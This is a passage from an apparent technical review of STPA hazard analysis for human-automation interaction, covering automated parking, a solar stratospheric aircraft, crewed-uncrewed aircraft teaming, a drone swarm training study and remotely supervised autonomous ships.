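The second question covers beliefs about the state of the automation, its behaviour and its surroundings. State means what the automation is doing now, such as which mode it is in, and behaviour means how it will respond to something. A driver can be right about one and wrong about the other. Thomas (2018) illustrates this in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* with an incident involving a Volvo XC60. The car's standard City Safety feature did not detect pedestrians, so a driver could know it was on and still be badly wrong about what it would do. Pedestrian detection required an optional $3,000 package, and even that would probably not have worked because the driver in the incident was accelerating.

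France intended the model for use in industry, partly to give human factors specialists and other engineers a shared basis for discussion. Official guidance is now available in SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), which has a 22-page appendix, J3187-1, on using STPA to evaluate how people and machines interact.

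### A driver who does not brake

France's main case is a system that parks a car while the driver supervises. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) presented the work, a collaboration between MIT and General Motors that included France and Thomas. Its example of an unsafe control action (UCA) is the driver not braking when the car is parking itself and the computer does not react to an obstacle.

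The analysts first list what the driver needs to know to brake at the right moment: whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting appropriately, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. They then ask how the driver could be wrong about each, and what might have caused the mistake.

| Belief about | How the driver could be wrong | Where to look for the origin |
|---|---|---|
| State | Thinks the system is on when it is off | Automatic mode changes, ignored commands, a new phase of the manoeuvre |
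| Behaviour | Thinks the system is reacting properly and will brake | What it does in other modes, past experience with it |
| Surroundings | Thinks there is no obstacle, or sees one but does not realise it is in the car's path | Changes in the surroundings, similar places in the past, poor feedback |

The remedy depends on why the driver gave the wrong command. If the system switched itself off and the driver didn't notice, the designers could make the signal more prominent. If the driver noticed the change but didn't understand it, the driver needs a clearer message or a system that changes mode less often.

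Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who knows they are unsure. The second driver may look around. A parking display that indicates when the system cannot detect what is behind the car could therefore be safer than one that shows an empty space.

The first row of the table does not quite fit the UCA. If the system is off, the car is no longer parking itself, so the context differs from the one the UCA describes. Later in the presentation, Green and colleagues reword the UCA and drop the driver's belief about whether the system is on. Thomas applies that belief more convincingly to steering. The driver briefly grabs the wheel, which turns the system off, and then lets go without realising that nobody is steering. The two cases need separate UCAs because a better obstacle sensor would not help a driver who has let go of the wheel.

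The last part of the model deals with a driver who correctly believes that the system is on, that an obstacle is in the way and that the computer has not reacted, but still does not brake. Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, or may try to switch the system off instead. The driver may also still be waiting for the computer to act.

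People who supervise automation that usually works can intervene too late because they wait to see whether it will act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car reverses at one metre per second and normally starts to brake one metre from an obstacle. A driver who waits to see whether it brakes has only one second left when it doesn't. If the driver takes a second to react, the car hits the obstacle. Telling this driver to pay attention would not help, because the driver was already watching. An earlier signal that the car has detected the obstacle might help, because the driver would know to brake sooner if the signal did not appear.

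### What changes as the car does more

Green and colleagues applied the method to four versions of the parking system, which they number by SAE's levels of driving automation. Each version gives the computer another task. The last column compares each version with the one above it.

| Version | Task added to the computer | Driver UCAs | Computer UCAs | Driver UCAs carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
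| Level 1 | Steering | 42 | 5 | n/a |
| Level 2a | Braking | 41 | 13 | 35 |
| Level 2b | Shifting gear and accelerating | 38 | 28 | 30 |
| Level 3 | Detecting and responding to objects and events | 44 | 28 | 32 |

The driver's list of UCAs ends slightly longer than it began, even though the computer takes over more of the driving. Between Level 2b and Level 3, the computer gains obstacle detection, but its 28 UCAs all stay the same, probably because it could already steer, brake, shift and accelerate and so needs no new commands. Meanwhile, six of the driver's UCAs disappear and 12 new ones replace them. A team would miss all 12 if it treated obstacle detection as a matter for the software engineers alone.

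As in the drone analysis, the counts do not measure risk, and the Level 3 car may well have fewer collisions than the Level 1 car. The overlap between levels is more useful to a design team. Of the 72 UCAs at Level 3, 60 carry over from Level 2b, so a team considering the extra feature can reuse most of its list and concentrate on the other 12.

A UCA reused across automation levels may need different loss scenarios at each level, because the same omission can have different causes. For example, a driver may fail to brake for an obstacle because they expect the car to do it. At Level 1 the car never brakes by itself. A driver who has just switched from a more capable car could still expect it to, but one parking manoeuvre would probably correct the mistake. At Levels 2a and 2b the car brakes as it parks, but not in response to obstacles. A driver who repeatedly sees it stop neatly may conclude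 that it would also stop for a child. At Level 3 that conclusion is usually correct, so the driver has good reason to rely on the car and may not brake when the computer misses an obstacle.

So the driver's evidence is misleading at Level 2, while at Level 3 it is good evidence for a belief that will occasionally be false. A message that the car does not brake for obstacles is a sensible remedy at Level 2 but would be untrue at Level 3.

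The model also fits some versions of automated parking better than others. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) points out that France's extension puts the human at the top of the control structure, which suits supervision. At Level 1, however, the computer steers while the driver works the pedals, so analysts may need a diagram that shows them controlling the car side by side.

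### A solar aircraft and its safety pilot

In *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, Stoll (2020) tried the extension on an aircraft that was still in design at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The aircraft is meant to carry up to 5 kg of equipment at an altitude of 15 to 20 km for at least 90 days. It has no landing gear and takes off from the top of a moving vehicle.

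For most of the flight, a remote pilot supervises by sending waypoints or flight parameters to the onboard computer. During takeoff and landing, a "safety pilot" on the ground watches the aircraft and flies it directly by remote control. The computer must then be in Safety Mode, in which it does not control the aircraft's attitude (its pitch, roll and yaw). If nobody controls the attitude before takeoff, the aircraft could tilt into the vehicle or suffer damaging loads.

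Stoll lists the safety pilot's possible beliefs about every other part of the system, including the launch driver, the flight director and the weather. For each UCA, the analyst then goes through the list to see which of them could be false. Four false beliefs could lead the safety pilot to leave the attitude alone:

- that the attitude needs no control at this stage, for example because the launch vehicle is standing still;
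- that the computer is in another mode and is controlling the attitude;
- that the computer controls the attitude in Safety Mode;
- that the flight director has already terminated the flight.

The second is a mistake about state, and the third is a mistake about behaviour. Stoll also finds that a pilot with correct beliefs might do nothing because they are too busy, or because they have flown similar aircraft and judge that this one will not need intervention.

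Stoll recommends designing the control surfaces to move to a defined position whenever the sticks are in neutral, so that the pilot knows where they are before touching anything. During operations, the crew should keep the launch vehicle from blocking the pilot's view of the points where the aircraft is attached, put the sun behind the pilot where possible, and not start when visibility is too poor. For training, the pilot should practise in a simulator that responds as quickly as the real aircraft, and do so again after a change of payload. Experienced pilots should keep practising too, because they may come to expect a delay from a launch driver who has reacted slowly several times, and the driver may then react quickly.

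Some of these recommendations conflict. Stoll suggests moving the pilot as close to the aircraft as possible, because the wind there may differ from the wind the pilot feels. But the same analysis requires the pilot to stay off the runway and out of the aircraft's airspace. Stoll does warn that remedies can create new hazards. Sunglasses, for example, protect the pilot's eyes but may make the aircraft harder to see.

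Stoll recommends a weaker remedy for the mode mistake, teaching the safety pilot that the computer is in Safety Mode during the start. This does not help if someone has left the computer in another mode, and the pilot receives only visual feedback from the aircraft, which does not show the mode directly. Stoll marks missing and inadequate feedback as not applicable to this UCA, mainly considering whether the pilot can see the aircraft. A mode light on the remote control would be an obvious candidate for a stronger remedy.

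Designers can also make the mistake less harmful. Thomas describes a type of gear lever that the US road safety regulator criticised as unintuitive and poor at showing drivers which gear they had selected. Drivers could get out without putting the car in Park. The Audi A8 had a similar lever, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out.

Stoll's control structure is also too abstract to resolve some physical problems. The safety pilot uses a remote control and talks to the launch driver by radio, and Stoll notes that nobody yet knew whether flying would take both hands. If it does, the pilot will have no hand free for the radio. Analysts can spot this possible conflict from the diagram, but they have to try the equipment to find out whether it occurs.

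### Mode confusion and over-reliance

Human-factors researchers have long used the term "mode confusion" for the kind of mistake the safety pilot made. Combéfis and Pecheur, in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, define it as the user thinking the system is doing one thing while it is doing another. They describe the system's actual behaviour and the user's mental model in separate formal models, and use formal methods to analyse the interaction. This analysis needs a fairly exact description of the modes. France's questions need less detail, so a team can ask them earlier, but it may not find every mismatch.

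Thomas's analysis of the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 shows how the three parts of France's model can combine in a case of mode confusion. The aircraft was flying too slowly with its engines at idle. Its autothrottle, which normally manages engine thrust, was in a mode called HOLD and would not add thrust. The pilots could take it out of HOLD by disconnecting the autopilot and switching off both flight directors, the displays that guide the pilots' steering. The pilot flying called out "flight director off" and assumed that the other pilot had done it. He therefore believed that the autothrottle had left HOLD and would add thrust, in which case raising the nose would have made sense.

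The callout led to a false belief about the mode, which made a dangerous command look right. Thomas recommends that the autothrottle's wake-up function also work in HOLD, so that its behaviour is consistent. As with the Mars lander, the dangerous combination is easier to see in hindsight, because a design team would have had to pick it out of many harmless ones.

Over-reliance is harder to fit into a table of beliefs because it develops over time. Parking Today's *Automation Anxiety* describes a 2020 study of automated parking in a Tesla Model X, which found that people who knew little about such features could start with high distrust. According to the article, trust can grow with repeated exposure. A team that tests its parking system only on newcomers may therefore see them intervene too often, but miss the experienced drivers who have stopped checking after many successful manoeuvres.

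Distrust also causes accidents. A nervous driver who is new to automated parking is the most likely to grab the wheel briefly, as in Thomas's steering scenario, and may then assume that the car is still parking itself.

France's model can accommodate both drivers, but only if the analyst thinks to ask about the hundredth manoeuvre as well as the first. It also does little to explain lapses of attention. A driver may know that the car cannot detect a child and still look at a phone because nothing has gone wrong for months. An analyst can record this as feedback the driver failed to take in or as a competing goal, but neither entry explains how long a person can keep watching a system that rarely needs intervention.

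*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017), a conference paper named after the thesis, applies the extension to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, one of the best-known failures of this kind. It examines how pilots control an aircraft's pitch while recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) write in *The limits of almost totally safe systems* that Airbus's designers had apparently not imagined a crew who could not recognise a prolonged stall. France's second question would at least prompt an analyst to write down "the crew does not believe the aircraft is stalled". But France and Thomas also had hindsight, so their paper cannot show that a team would have taken this belief seriously before the accident. Oliver and colleagues expect such gaps to remain in any design, and argue for helping crews keep the mental skills they need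 in rare emergencies.

### How often will it happen?

The extension helps explain why a supervisor might give the wrong command, but not how often it would happen. Stoll gives two reasons why failure rates for human tasks are hard to assign. Researchers do not understand average human behaviour well enough, and the rate changes with the person's surroundings, workload and the complexity of the task. A rate measured with one version of a display may be wrong for the next. Yet a team with 40 scenarios and a limited budget needs some idea of which mistakes are common.

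Trials with people can help explain why a supervisor gives the wrong command. In *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, de Visser, Phillips and colleagues had participants park a Tesla Model X both by hand and with its Autopark feature. They recorded how often parking succeeded, how long it took and when people intervened, along with trust, workload, and eye and head movements. Eye movements are especially useful because they can help distinguish a driver who never looked at an obstacle from one who looked and waited.

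Measuring only drivers' stress can miss a system's effect on their behaviour. MIT News reports a trial of a different Ford system, which warned drivers of oncoming traffic as they backed out of a parking space. Drivers' heart rates and reported stress fell by less than 5%, but they were 33% more likely to yield.

Rare errors are hard to observe directly in trials. Suppose a driver fails to brake for an undetected obstacle once in 1,000 such encounters. If 40 people each have six such encounters, the chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21%. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 encounters.

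The team can learn more from the same 40 people by testing an earlier step in a scenario. In a simulator, they could switch the parking system off when a driver touches the wheel and time how long the driver takes to notice. If 15 of the 40 still have their hands off the wheel after three seconds, the team has reason to change the design, even without knowing how many crashes the existing one would have caused.

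## Crewed and uncrewed aircraft sharing control

A fighter pilot who leads an uncrewed wingman supervises one aircraft while flying another. The wingman's software may turn or climb without the pilot's approval, so both controllers, the pilot and the software, can change the distance between the two aircraft. Engineers need to decide which controller has authority over what, and what information each needs about the other, before anyone designs a cockpit display or a radio link.

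Robertson's MIT thesis, *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (2019), supervised by Leveson, examined this arrangement. The US Air Force Research Laboratory hopes to develop an uncrewed wingman that can fly where crewed fighters cannot, take over long, boring searches, and keep aircrew out of the enemy's firing range. According to Robertson, doubts about safety and security are the main limit on such teams. Robertson chose STPA because earlier analyses of autonomous aircraft had focused on component reliability.

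Robertson's concerns include security. An enemy who gained access to the team's imagery or communications could make the mission fail and prepare a counterattack, even if both aircraft flew perfectly. Radio silence would reduce this risk, but it would take away the feedback the pilot needs to supervise the wingman. The designers would have to either give the wingman more authority to act alone during radio silence or accept some risk of interception.

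Authority can also change during a flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes two analyses of crewed-uncrewed teaming, the second expanding the first, that divided a mission into eight phases. For example, a ground station might control the wingman at takeoff, and the lead pilot might take over later. A single control structure can show both links, but not when authority passes from the ground station to the pilot.

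### Nine dynamics of collaborative control

Andrew Kopeikin, who co-wrote the analysis of one operator supervising several drones, later extended STPA to teams of controllers in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024). The extension, STPA-Teaming, adds nine "dynamics" to the control structure so that analysts have to consider each one explicitly. The wingman examples below are invented.

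| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers' process models agree where they need to | Pilot and wingman both expect the wingman to give way |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate without one commanding the other | Two wingmen divide a search area |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help each other complete a control loop | The wingman's radar shows the pilot where to steer |
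| Shared authority | Several controllers may control the same process | Pilot and software can both steer the wingman |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands authority to another | The ground station hands the wingman to the pilot |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes over time | The wingman may turn freely, except in close formation |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who commands whom changes | Another pilot takes over as leader |
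| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the team | A wingman leaves to refuel |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A mountain blocks the radio |

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) used the same list in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including drone light shows and aircraft flying in formation. Systems that existed only as designs had more complex interactions than those already in service. Kopeikin and co-authors warn that the sample is not representative, but the pattern suggests that designers are planning forms of teamwork that engineers have little operating experience with.

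### Two aircraft with one command each

Basic STPA examines one controller's command at a time, while STPA-Teaming looks for unsafe combinations of control actions, which can arise from gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority.

Suppose a piloted lead aircraft and its software-controlled wingman are converging at the same altitude. The pilot and the software each have one command, "climb", and both aircraft climb at the same rate. Each controller either gives the command or doesn't, so an analyst has to judge four combinations in each context.

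| Lead pilot | Wingman's software | Clear sky above both | Other traffic just above the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not climb | Does not climb | **Unsafe:** they stay on a collision course (gap) | **Unsafe:** same reason |
| Climbs | Does not climb | Safe | **Unsafe:** the lead climbs into the traffic (mismatch) |
| Does not climb | Climbs | Safe | Safe |
| Climbs | Climbs | **Unsafe:** they climb together and still converge (overlap) | **Unsafe:** same reason, and the lead may hit the traffic |

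An analyst cannot judge whether "the wingman does not climb" is safe without knowing what the lead is doing. A careful analyst using basic STPA would probably write the lead's behaviour into the context of an unsafe control action (UCA), but the table makes this harder to forget.

The obvious remedy for one problem can cause another. Telling both controllers to climb whenever they are in doubt would prevent the case where neither climbs, but create the case where both do. A rule that only the wingman climbs would work in both cases, but it would fail if the traffic were above the wingman. The wingman would then need a way to tell the pilot that it cannot climb, and the pilot would need authority to act instead.

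An aircraft can also receive conflicting instructions from higher levels of the control structure. *Delegation for authority and autonomy* (2014) models a case inspired by the mid-air collision at Überlingen, in which an air traffic controller gives an aircraft one instruction and its onboard traffic system gives the opposite instruction. Both may be acting within their authority, so the design needs a rule for which instruction takes priority.

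### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

With two controllers that can each give the same two commands, the table grows to 16 rows. In general, *n* controllers with *m* commands each have 2ⁿᵐ combinations of giving and withholding them. Three controllers with four commands each would have 4,096 combinations, not counting the different contexts the analyst would also have to consider.

Timing adds further combinations. Kopeikin and co-authors list eight for two controllers and two commands, such as one controller starting its command before the other has ended a different one. To handle this growth, Kopeikin proposes an algorithm that works on abstractions of the combinations and automates part of the search.

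Abstraction can reduce the number of combinations an analyst has to judge separately. For example, ten wingmen can each leave the formation to investigate a radar contact, and the mission needs exactly one of them to go. There are 1,024 combinations of wingmen going or staying, but the analyst can start with three groups: nobody goes, one goes, or several go. If sending several is always unsafe in this context, one judgement covers all 1,013 combinations in the last group.

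The saving depends on choosing groups whose members are alike. "One goes" includes the case in which the wingman that goes is short of fuel, so the analyst has to split that group again even though it looks safe. The analyst can't tell from the arithmetic that fuel is the relevant difference. A computer can list the combinations, but someone who understands the mission still has to supply the contexts.

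### Handing over authority

A transfer of authority can produce both a gap and an overlap. Suppose the ground station hands the wingman to the lead pilot, a message takes two seconds each way, and the pilot takes over the moment the message arrives. (The times are invented.)

If the ground station gives up control as soon as it sends the message, nobody controls the wingman for two seconds. If the message gets lost, nobody controls it until someone notices. If the ground station instead waits for an acknowledgement, it and the pilot both have authority for two seconds. If the acknowledgement gets lost, both will keep operating as if in charge.

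A shorter delay reduces the problem but doesn't protect against a lost message. The engineers have to choose the less dangerous case and plan for it. They might have the wingman hold a safe course when nobody commands it, or obey the pilot over the ground station when both command it. Either choice gives the wingman's software the new responsibility of tracking who has authority over it. The software needs feedback about the transfer to do this, so the handover message must reach the wingman as well as the ground station and the pilot.

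*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) approaches the same problem without STPA. It models the person and the machine as two separate loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and examines how they share information. The loops may run at very different speeds, which matters in a handover because an uncrewed wingman could make several decisions in the time a pilot takes to read one message. The method covers only the failures that autonomy introduces and leaves the rest to human factors and system safety engineers.

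### What the second analysis found

Once analysts identify an unsafe combination, they look for its causes in each controller and then in the nine dynamics. In the climbing example, the wingman might misjudge the lead's altitude, which is a cause within one controller. The cause could also be collaborative, if each controller judges the altitude correctly but expects the other to give way.

Kopeikin tried the method on a crewed-uncrewed aircraft team and reports causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system missed. The result is plausible because the method extends STPA to look for causes in how controllers work together, on which basic STPA gives less guidance. But Kopeikin both devised the method and made the comparison. A second analysis of a system also tends to find more than the first, as may have happened when Thornberry revisited the In-Trail Procedure. A fairer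 test would give the same design to two new teams, with only one of them using the extension.

Bishop's thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), also used STPA-Teaming to analyse an early concept for linking aircraft by laser. The aircraft have to keep their lasers pointed at each other in flight, so neither can maintain the link alone. Bishop found scenarios involving component failures, unsafe decisions within one controller, and flawed coordination between several. The thesis shows that a second analyst can apply the method, but Leveson supervised both it and Kopeikin's, so it is not evidence of how well the method works outside the group that developed it.

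### A conceptual architecture before a physical one

The remedies in the climbing and handover examples assign responsibilities, and a team can choose among them before choosing any equipment. In *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, Leveson uses STPA to generate high-level safety requirements that then help engineers design the architecture.

The next step is a conceptual architecture, a control structure that shows the control behaviour the engineers want without yet specifying who or what will provide it. Poh (2025), in *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures*, cites a 2019 white paper by Leveson on this approach and sets out a procedure, using air traffic management for air taxis as the example.

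Poh starts with a loss scenario in which the traffic manager knows that two aircraft may collide but is busy with other conflicts. One resulting requirement is that the manager must resolve every conflict it identifies, which creates the responsibility "prevent conflicts". This responsibility needs a control action (changing an aircraft's trajectory) and feedback (an acknowledgement and a combined picture of the airspace). Maintaining that picture is a second responsibility, which needs each aircraft's position and planned route. At this point, a person, a computer on the ground or the aircraft themselves could maintain the picture.

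Poh assigns the responsibilities only after this. In the centralised option, the traffic manager prevents conflicts. In the decentralised option, the aircraft prevent them and the manager keeps the other four responsibilities. Poh analyses both options with STPA, merges the scenarios into one list and marks where each occurs. Scenarios that occur in both options give no reason to prefer either, so the criteria for choosing come from those that occur in only one. These criteria include how well the controllers cope with several conflicts at once, how quickly they respond in crowded airspace, and how vulnerable their instructions are to communication errors.

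Poh counts 19 benefits and trade-offs found this way, compared with nine in two earlier publications. The largest difference is in feedback and other inputs, where Poh counts five and the earlier publications have none. Both counts are three for the path that carries commands. Like the totals in the drone analysis, these numbers depend on how finely the analyst divides the findings, and Poh did the counting. Although the totals don't seem useful to a team choosing between two diagrams, the list of differences still does.

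The wingman's designers could likewise assign responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart to the pilot, to the wingman, or to the wingman unless the pilot intervenes. The last option requires a transfer of authority to the pilot when there is least time for it.

A person can remain responsible for the outcome of a task that software performs. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett points out that, under US aviation rules, the pilot in command can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but remains legally responsible for the flight. If the architecture assigns collision avoidance to software, a pilot with that responsibility still needs enough feedback to know when to take over.

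### Tracing a decision back to its reason

By the time programmers write the wingman's software, the people who decided that it should give way may have left the project. Kopeikin therefore adapts Intent Specification, which organises a system's documentation into levels. Each level describes how the system achieves what the level above it specifies, so a reader can trace a design decision up to the reasons for it. The right-hand column applies the levels to the climbing example.

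| Level | Contents | Climbing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System purpose | Goals, losses and hazards | The aircraft must keep a minimum separation |
| 2. Design principles | Conceptual architecture, with its unsafe combinations and loss scenarios | Only the wingman climbs, unless it reports that it cannot |
| 3. System architecture | Interfaces between components and with the environment | A message from the wingman to the lead: "unable to climb" |
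| 4–6. Lower levels | Component design, implementation and operation | The wingman's code, the pilot's display and training |

Kopeikin's version also links each loss scenario to the decisions about the nine dynamics, such as who shares authority and how it changes hands. Suppose an engineer wants to delete the "unable to climb" message to save radio capacity. The engineer can follow the links to the rule that only the wingman climbs, then to the combination in which neither aircraft climbs, and see that deleting the message requires a new rule for avoiding collisions.

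The same structure includes verification, so a tester could follow the link in the other direction and block the message in a simulator to see what the pilot does. The links record why the team made a decision, which helps when the decision turns out badly, but they cannot show that it was sound. The team must also keep the links up to date, or the recorded reasons will refer to a design that no longer exists.

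### Coordination in a Norwegian drone swarm

An older extension, STPA-Coordination, starts with the relationship between the decision-makers. Kip Johnson (not the Johnson who wrote the drone thesis) developed it in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). It uses four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination may need, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Johnson applied it to the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and reports that it produced insights missing from the official functional hazard analysis. As with STPA-Teaming, this comparison comes from the method's developer.

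Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination differs from communication. The converging aircraft, for example, could exchange perfect position reports and then both climb. If they followed an agreed rule that only the wingman climbs, they could avoid each other without exchanging any messages, as long as the wingman was free to climb.

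In the thesis *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (2024), Pennington also applied STPA-Coordination to an uncrewed wingman in air combat. The thesis lists 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Pennington and colleagues report that entering an analysis of this kind into a systems engineering model took 54 hours. That is a modest amount of time for an aircraft programme, though it depends on having someone who knows both the method and the modelling language.

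These analyses worked from a concept, whereas Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) had real operators to observe for *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment runs a five-day course for operators of its Valkyrie drone swarm, with classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees alternate between two roles while managing up to three drones. The mission operator assigns and monitors tasks, and the vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries.

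Stensrud and colleagues analysed two sessions from 1 February 2024, using voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Strong gusts interrupted the first session, and the trainees completed the second in poor visibility under low cloud. The analysis picked out three main problems:

- **Unclear authority.** When trainees switched roles, they sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, which delayed tasks.
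- **Too many alerts.** Messages such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late.
- **Unpredictable automation.** The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the system would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task.

The third problem resembles the wrong beliefs about behaviour that France includes in a model of the human controller. The automation did what its designers intended, but the operators could not predict it. Stensrud and colleagues recommend showing task status and command authority more clearly, filtering alerts by priority, and training with opponents that change their behaviour.

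They also write that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" predictability and clarity of authority. The study does not support this, because it reports no measurements from before and after the changes. Nor does it support their claim that the method was more complete than ad hoc analysis could be, since nobody carried out an ad hoc analysis of the same sessions. Observers who heard a trainee mistake an order for a suggestion might well have recommended clearer authority without STPA. The evidence for the problems themselves is better, because they arose while people were using the system in bad weather.

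The study also took place after early design, when Valkyrie already had working drones and an interface, so clarifying authority meant changing a screen or a training course. A team with only a diagram could have asked whether one person should hold both roles, or whether a drone should accept commands from only one operator at a time.

An analyst using STPA-Teaming on the Norwegian role switch would list the possible combinations: both operators command the same drone, neither does, or one stops before the other starts. The list would show which overlaps and gaps the software must prevent. With STPA-Coordination, the analyst would ask whether the operators had a shared understanding of who was in charge, a way to communicate it and enough feedback to notice a mistake. Both methods cover authority and agreement between controllers, but even if software prevented two people from commanding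 one drone, a trainee could still be unsure whether a colleague had just given an order.

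## Ships and quarry machines supervised from a control room

Analysts could watch the Norwegian trainees at work and see who commanded which drone. A team designing an uncrewed cargo ship has no operation to watch, but it still needs a control structure before it can identify unsafe control actions (UCAs). It is hard to decide which functions the software needs, what information those functions must exchange, and what should reach the person on shore.

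In *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) explain how this problem limited earlier work on autonomous ships. Some analysts skipped the control structure diagram, and others drew one so simple that their results were very general. The team, mostly from Aalto University in Finland, tried to build a more detailed diagram from what people already know about ordinary ships.

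### A diagram based on ordinary ships

Chaal and colleagues assume that software will take over the crew's work function by function. Their framework has three parts:

1. The analysts list the ship's functions, using an earlier review of the literature on autonomous ships and the international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW. They put a shore control centre at the top, a "virtual captain" program below it, and functions such as navigation below that.
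2. They draw the organisations around the ship, using a code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that sets out its member states' duties.
3. They take one function at a time and ask experienced seafarers how they perform it, to find the missing commands and feedback.

The third part was needed because the first diagram had only vertical arrows. Developers were working separately on functions such as object detection and collision avoidance, and there was no information yet about how these would fit together.

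Chaal and colleagues tried the third part on navigation in the open sea. They held a session with two captains, a chief mate, a deck officer and an engineer officer, who had between five and 20 years' experience on board. The questions came from an early concept analysis method related to STPA. For collision avoidance, the answers fed into the diagram like this:

| Question | Seafarers' answer | Place in the diagram |
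|---|---|---|
| What information do you need? | Position, heading and speed of the ship and of nearby objects; the planned route; the company's limits on how close another ship may come | Inputs to the collision avoidance controller |
| Where does it come from? | Positioning equipment, the voyage plan, the lookout, the captain | Arrows from the positioning, route planning and lookout functions, and from the navigation controller above |
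| What do you do with it? | Check the risk, change the path, tell the captain if the situation is serious | Commands to the path planner, and a warning to the navigation controller |
| What else affects your decision? | The ship's stability, manoeuvrability and available power | Only partly included, because the team had not yet worked out the other ship systems |

The seafarers added two functions that were missing from the literature review. One checks that a new path will not run the ship aground, which a designer concentrating on other ships could easily forget. The other controls the ship's lights, which show other vessels what the ship is doing.

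They also corrected the order of events. Officers assess the risk of collision with an object, and change course if necessary, before they know what the object is. Chaal and colleagues therefore sent detected objects straight to the collision avoidance controller, so that the software would not lose time identifying each one first.

The officers knew which instruments to trust in different conditions. Near the coast they rely first on the electronic chart and double-check with binoculars. Far from land they rely more on radar, and even more at night. The diagram therefore needed an arrow carrying the visibility level to the lookout function, so that the software could also adjust its settings to the visibility.

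The interviews provide more information about the software's job than the supervisor's because the questions concern work that people do on board, where no job exactly matches the shore operator's. The closest they come is a list of occasions when officers call the captain, such as losing the ship's position, a critical sensor problem or an imminent collision, which is a useful first list of alerts for the shore operator. But a captain who comes to the bridge already knows the ship and can look out of the window, while a shore operator may have been dealing with a different ship a moment earlier.

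### Who oversees the control centre?

The second part of the framework exposed a gap in the oversight of shore control centres. A ship answers to the flag state that registers it, the port state whose harbour it enters and the coastal state whose waters it crosses. In 2020 nobody knew which of these would oversee a shore control centre, so Chaal and colleagues drew the centre under all three. They suggested that the system might need a single controller to apply one standard to all centres.

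The IMO has since settled part of this question. In May 2026 it adopted a common standard for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July. But there is still no single controller. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, each ship's flag administration must certify the centre that operates the ship. A centre with ships under three flags would therefore answer to three administrations. The code is voluntary, and a mandatory version will not come into force before 2032.

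Da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that, under the code, every autonomous ship should also have a human master, who may work from a remote centre but must be able to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any time. A "virtual captain" can still coordinate the ship's functions, but an analyst now has to draw a human master above it in the ship's diagram and examine each handover between masters.

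Analysts starting today should find the diagram easier to draw because, under the code, a ship's concept of operations should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, how people and software divide them, who supervises them and from where. Da Luz warns that naming a responsible master is not enough if that person lacks the information, time or means to act. Analysts can use the control structure to check whether the master has these, as in the drone analysis.

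### The remote operator's mistakes

*Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) focuses on the operator in the remote control centre. In its control structure, the operator sends commands through an interface to the ship's autonomous control system, which commands the navigation system. The structure treats the interface as a separate component, so the analysts can examine what happens if it relays an outdated command or blocks a necessary one.

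Hasbullah and Theotokatos find that the operator may fail to send a command because information arrives late, or may send the wrong one after misreading the data or being confused by the display. A transmission delay may lead the operator to send a command at the wrong time, and the interface may prevent the operator from overriding the ship. The underlying causes they name include distraction, fatigue, poor training and mental strain.

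They write some of these causes into the UCAs, although causes belong in the loss scenarios. The UCA "The operator does not order a turn when the ship is on a collision course" would allow for other causes, such as an operator who waits to see whether the ship turns by itself, like the driver in the parking example. Their loss scenarios mostly list outcomes, such as a collision or engine damage, instead of causes.

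Two of their countermeasures could make other UCAs worse. Requiring the operator to confirm critical commands would further delay a command that is already late. Making the interface reject commands outside a safe range could block the only manoeuvre that avoids a collision, leaving the operator again unable to override the ship. The designers would need to decide which checks an emergency command may bypass.

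### STPA inside an engineering model

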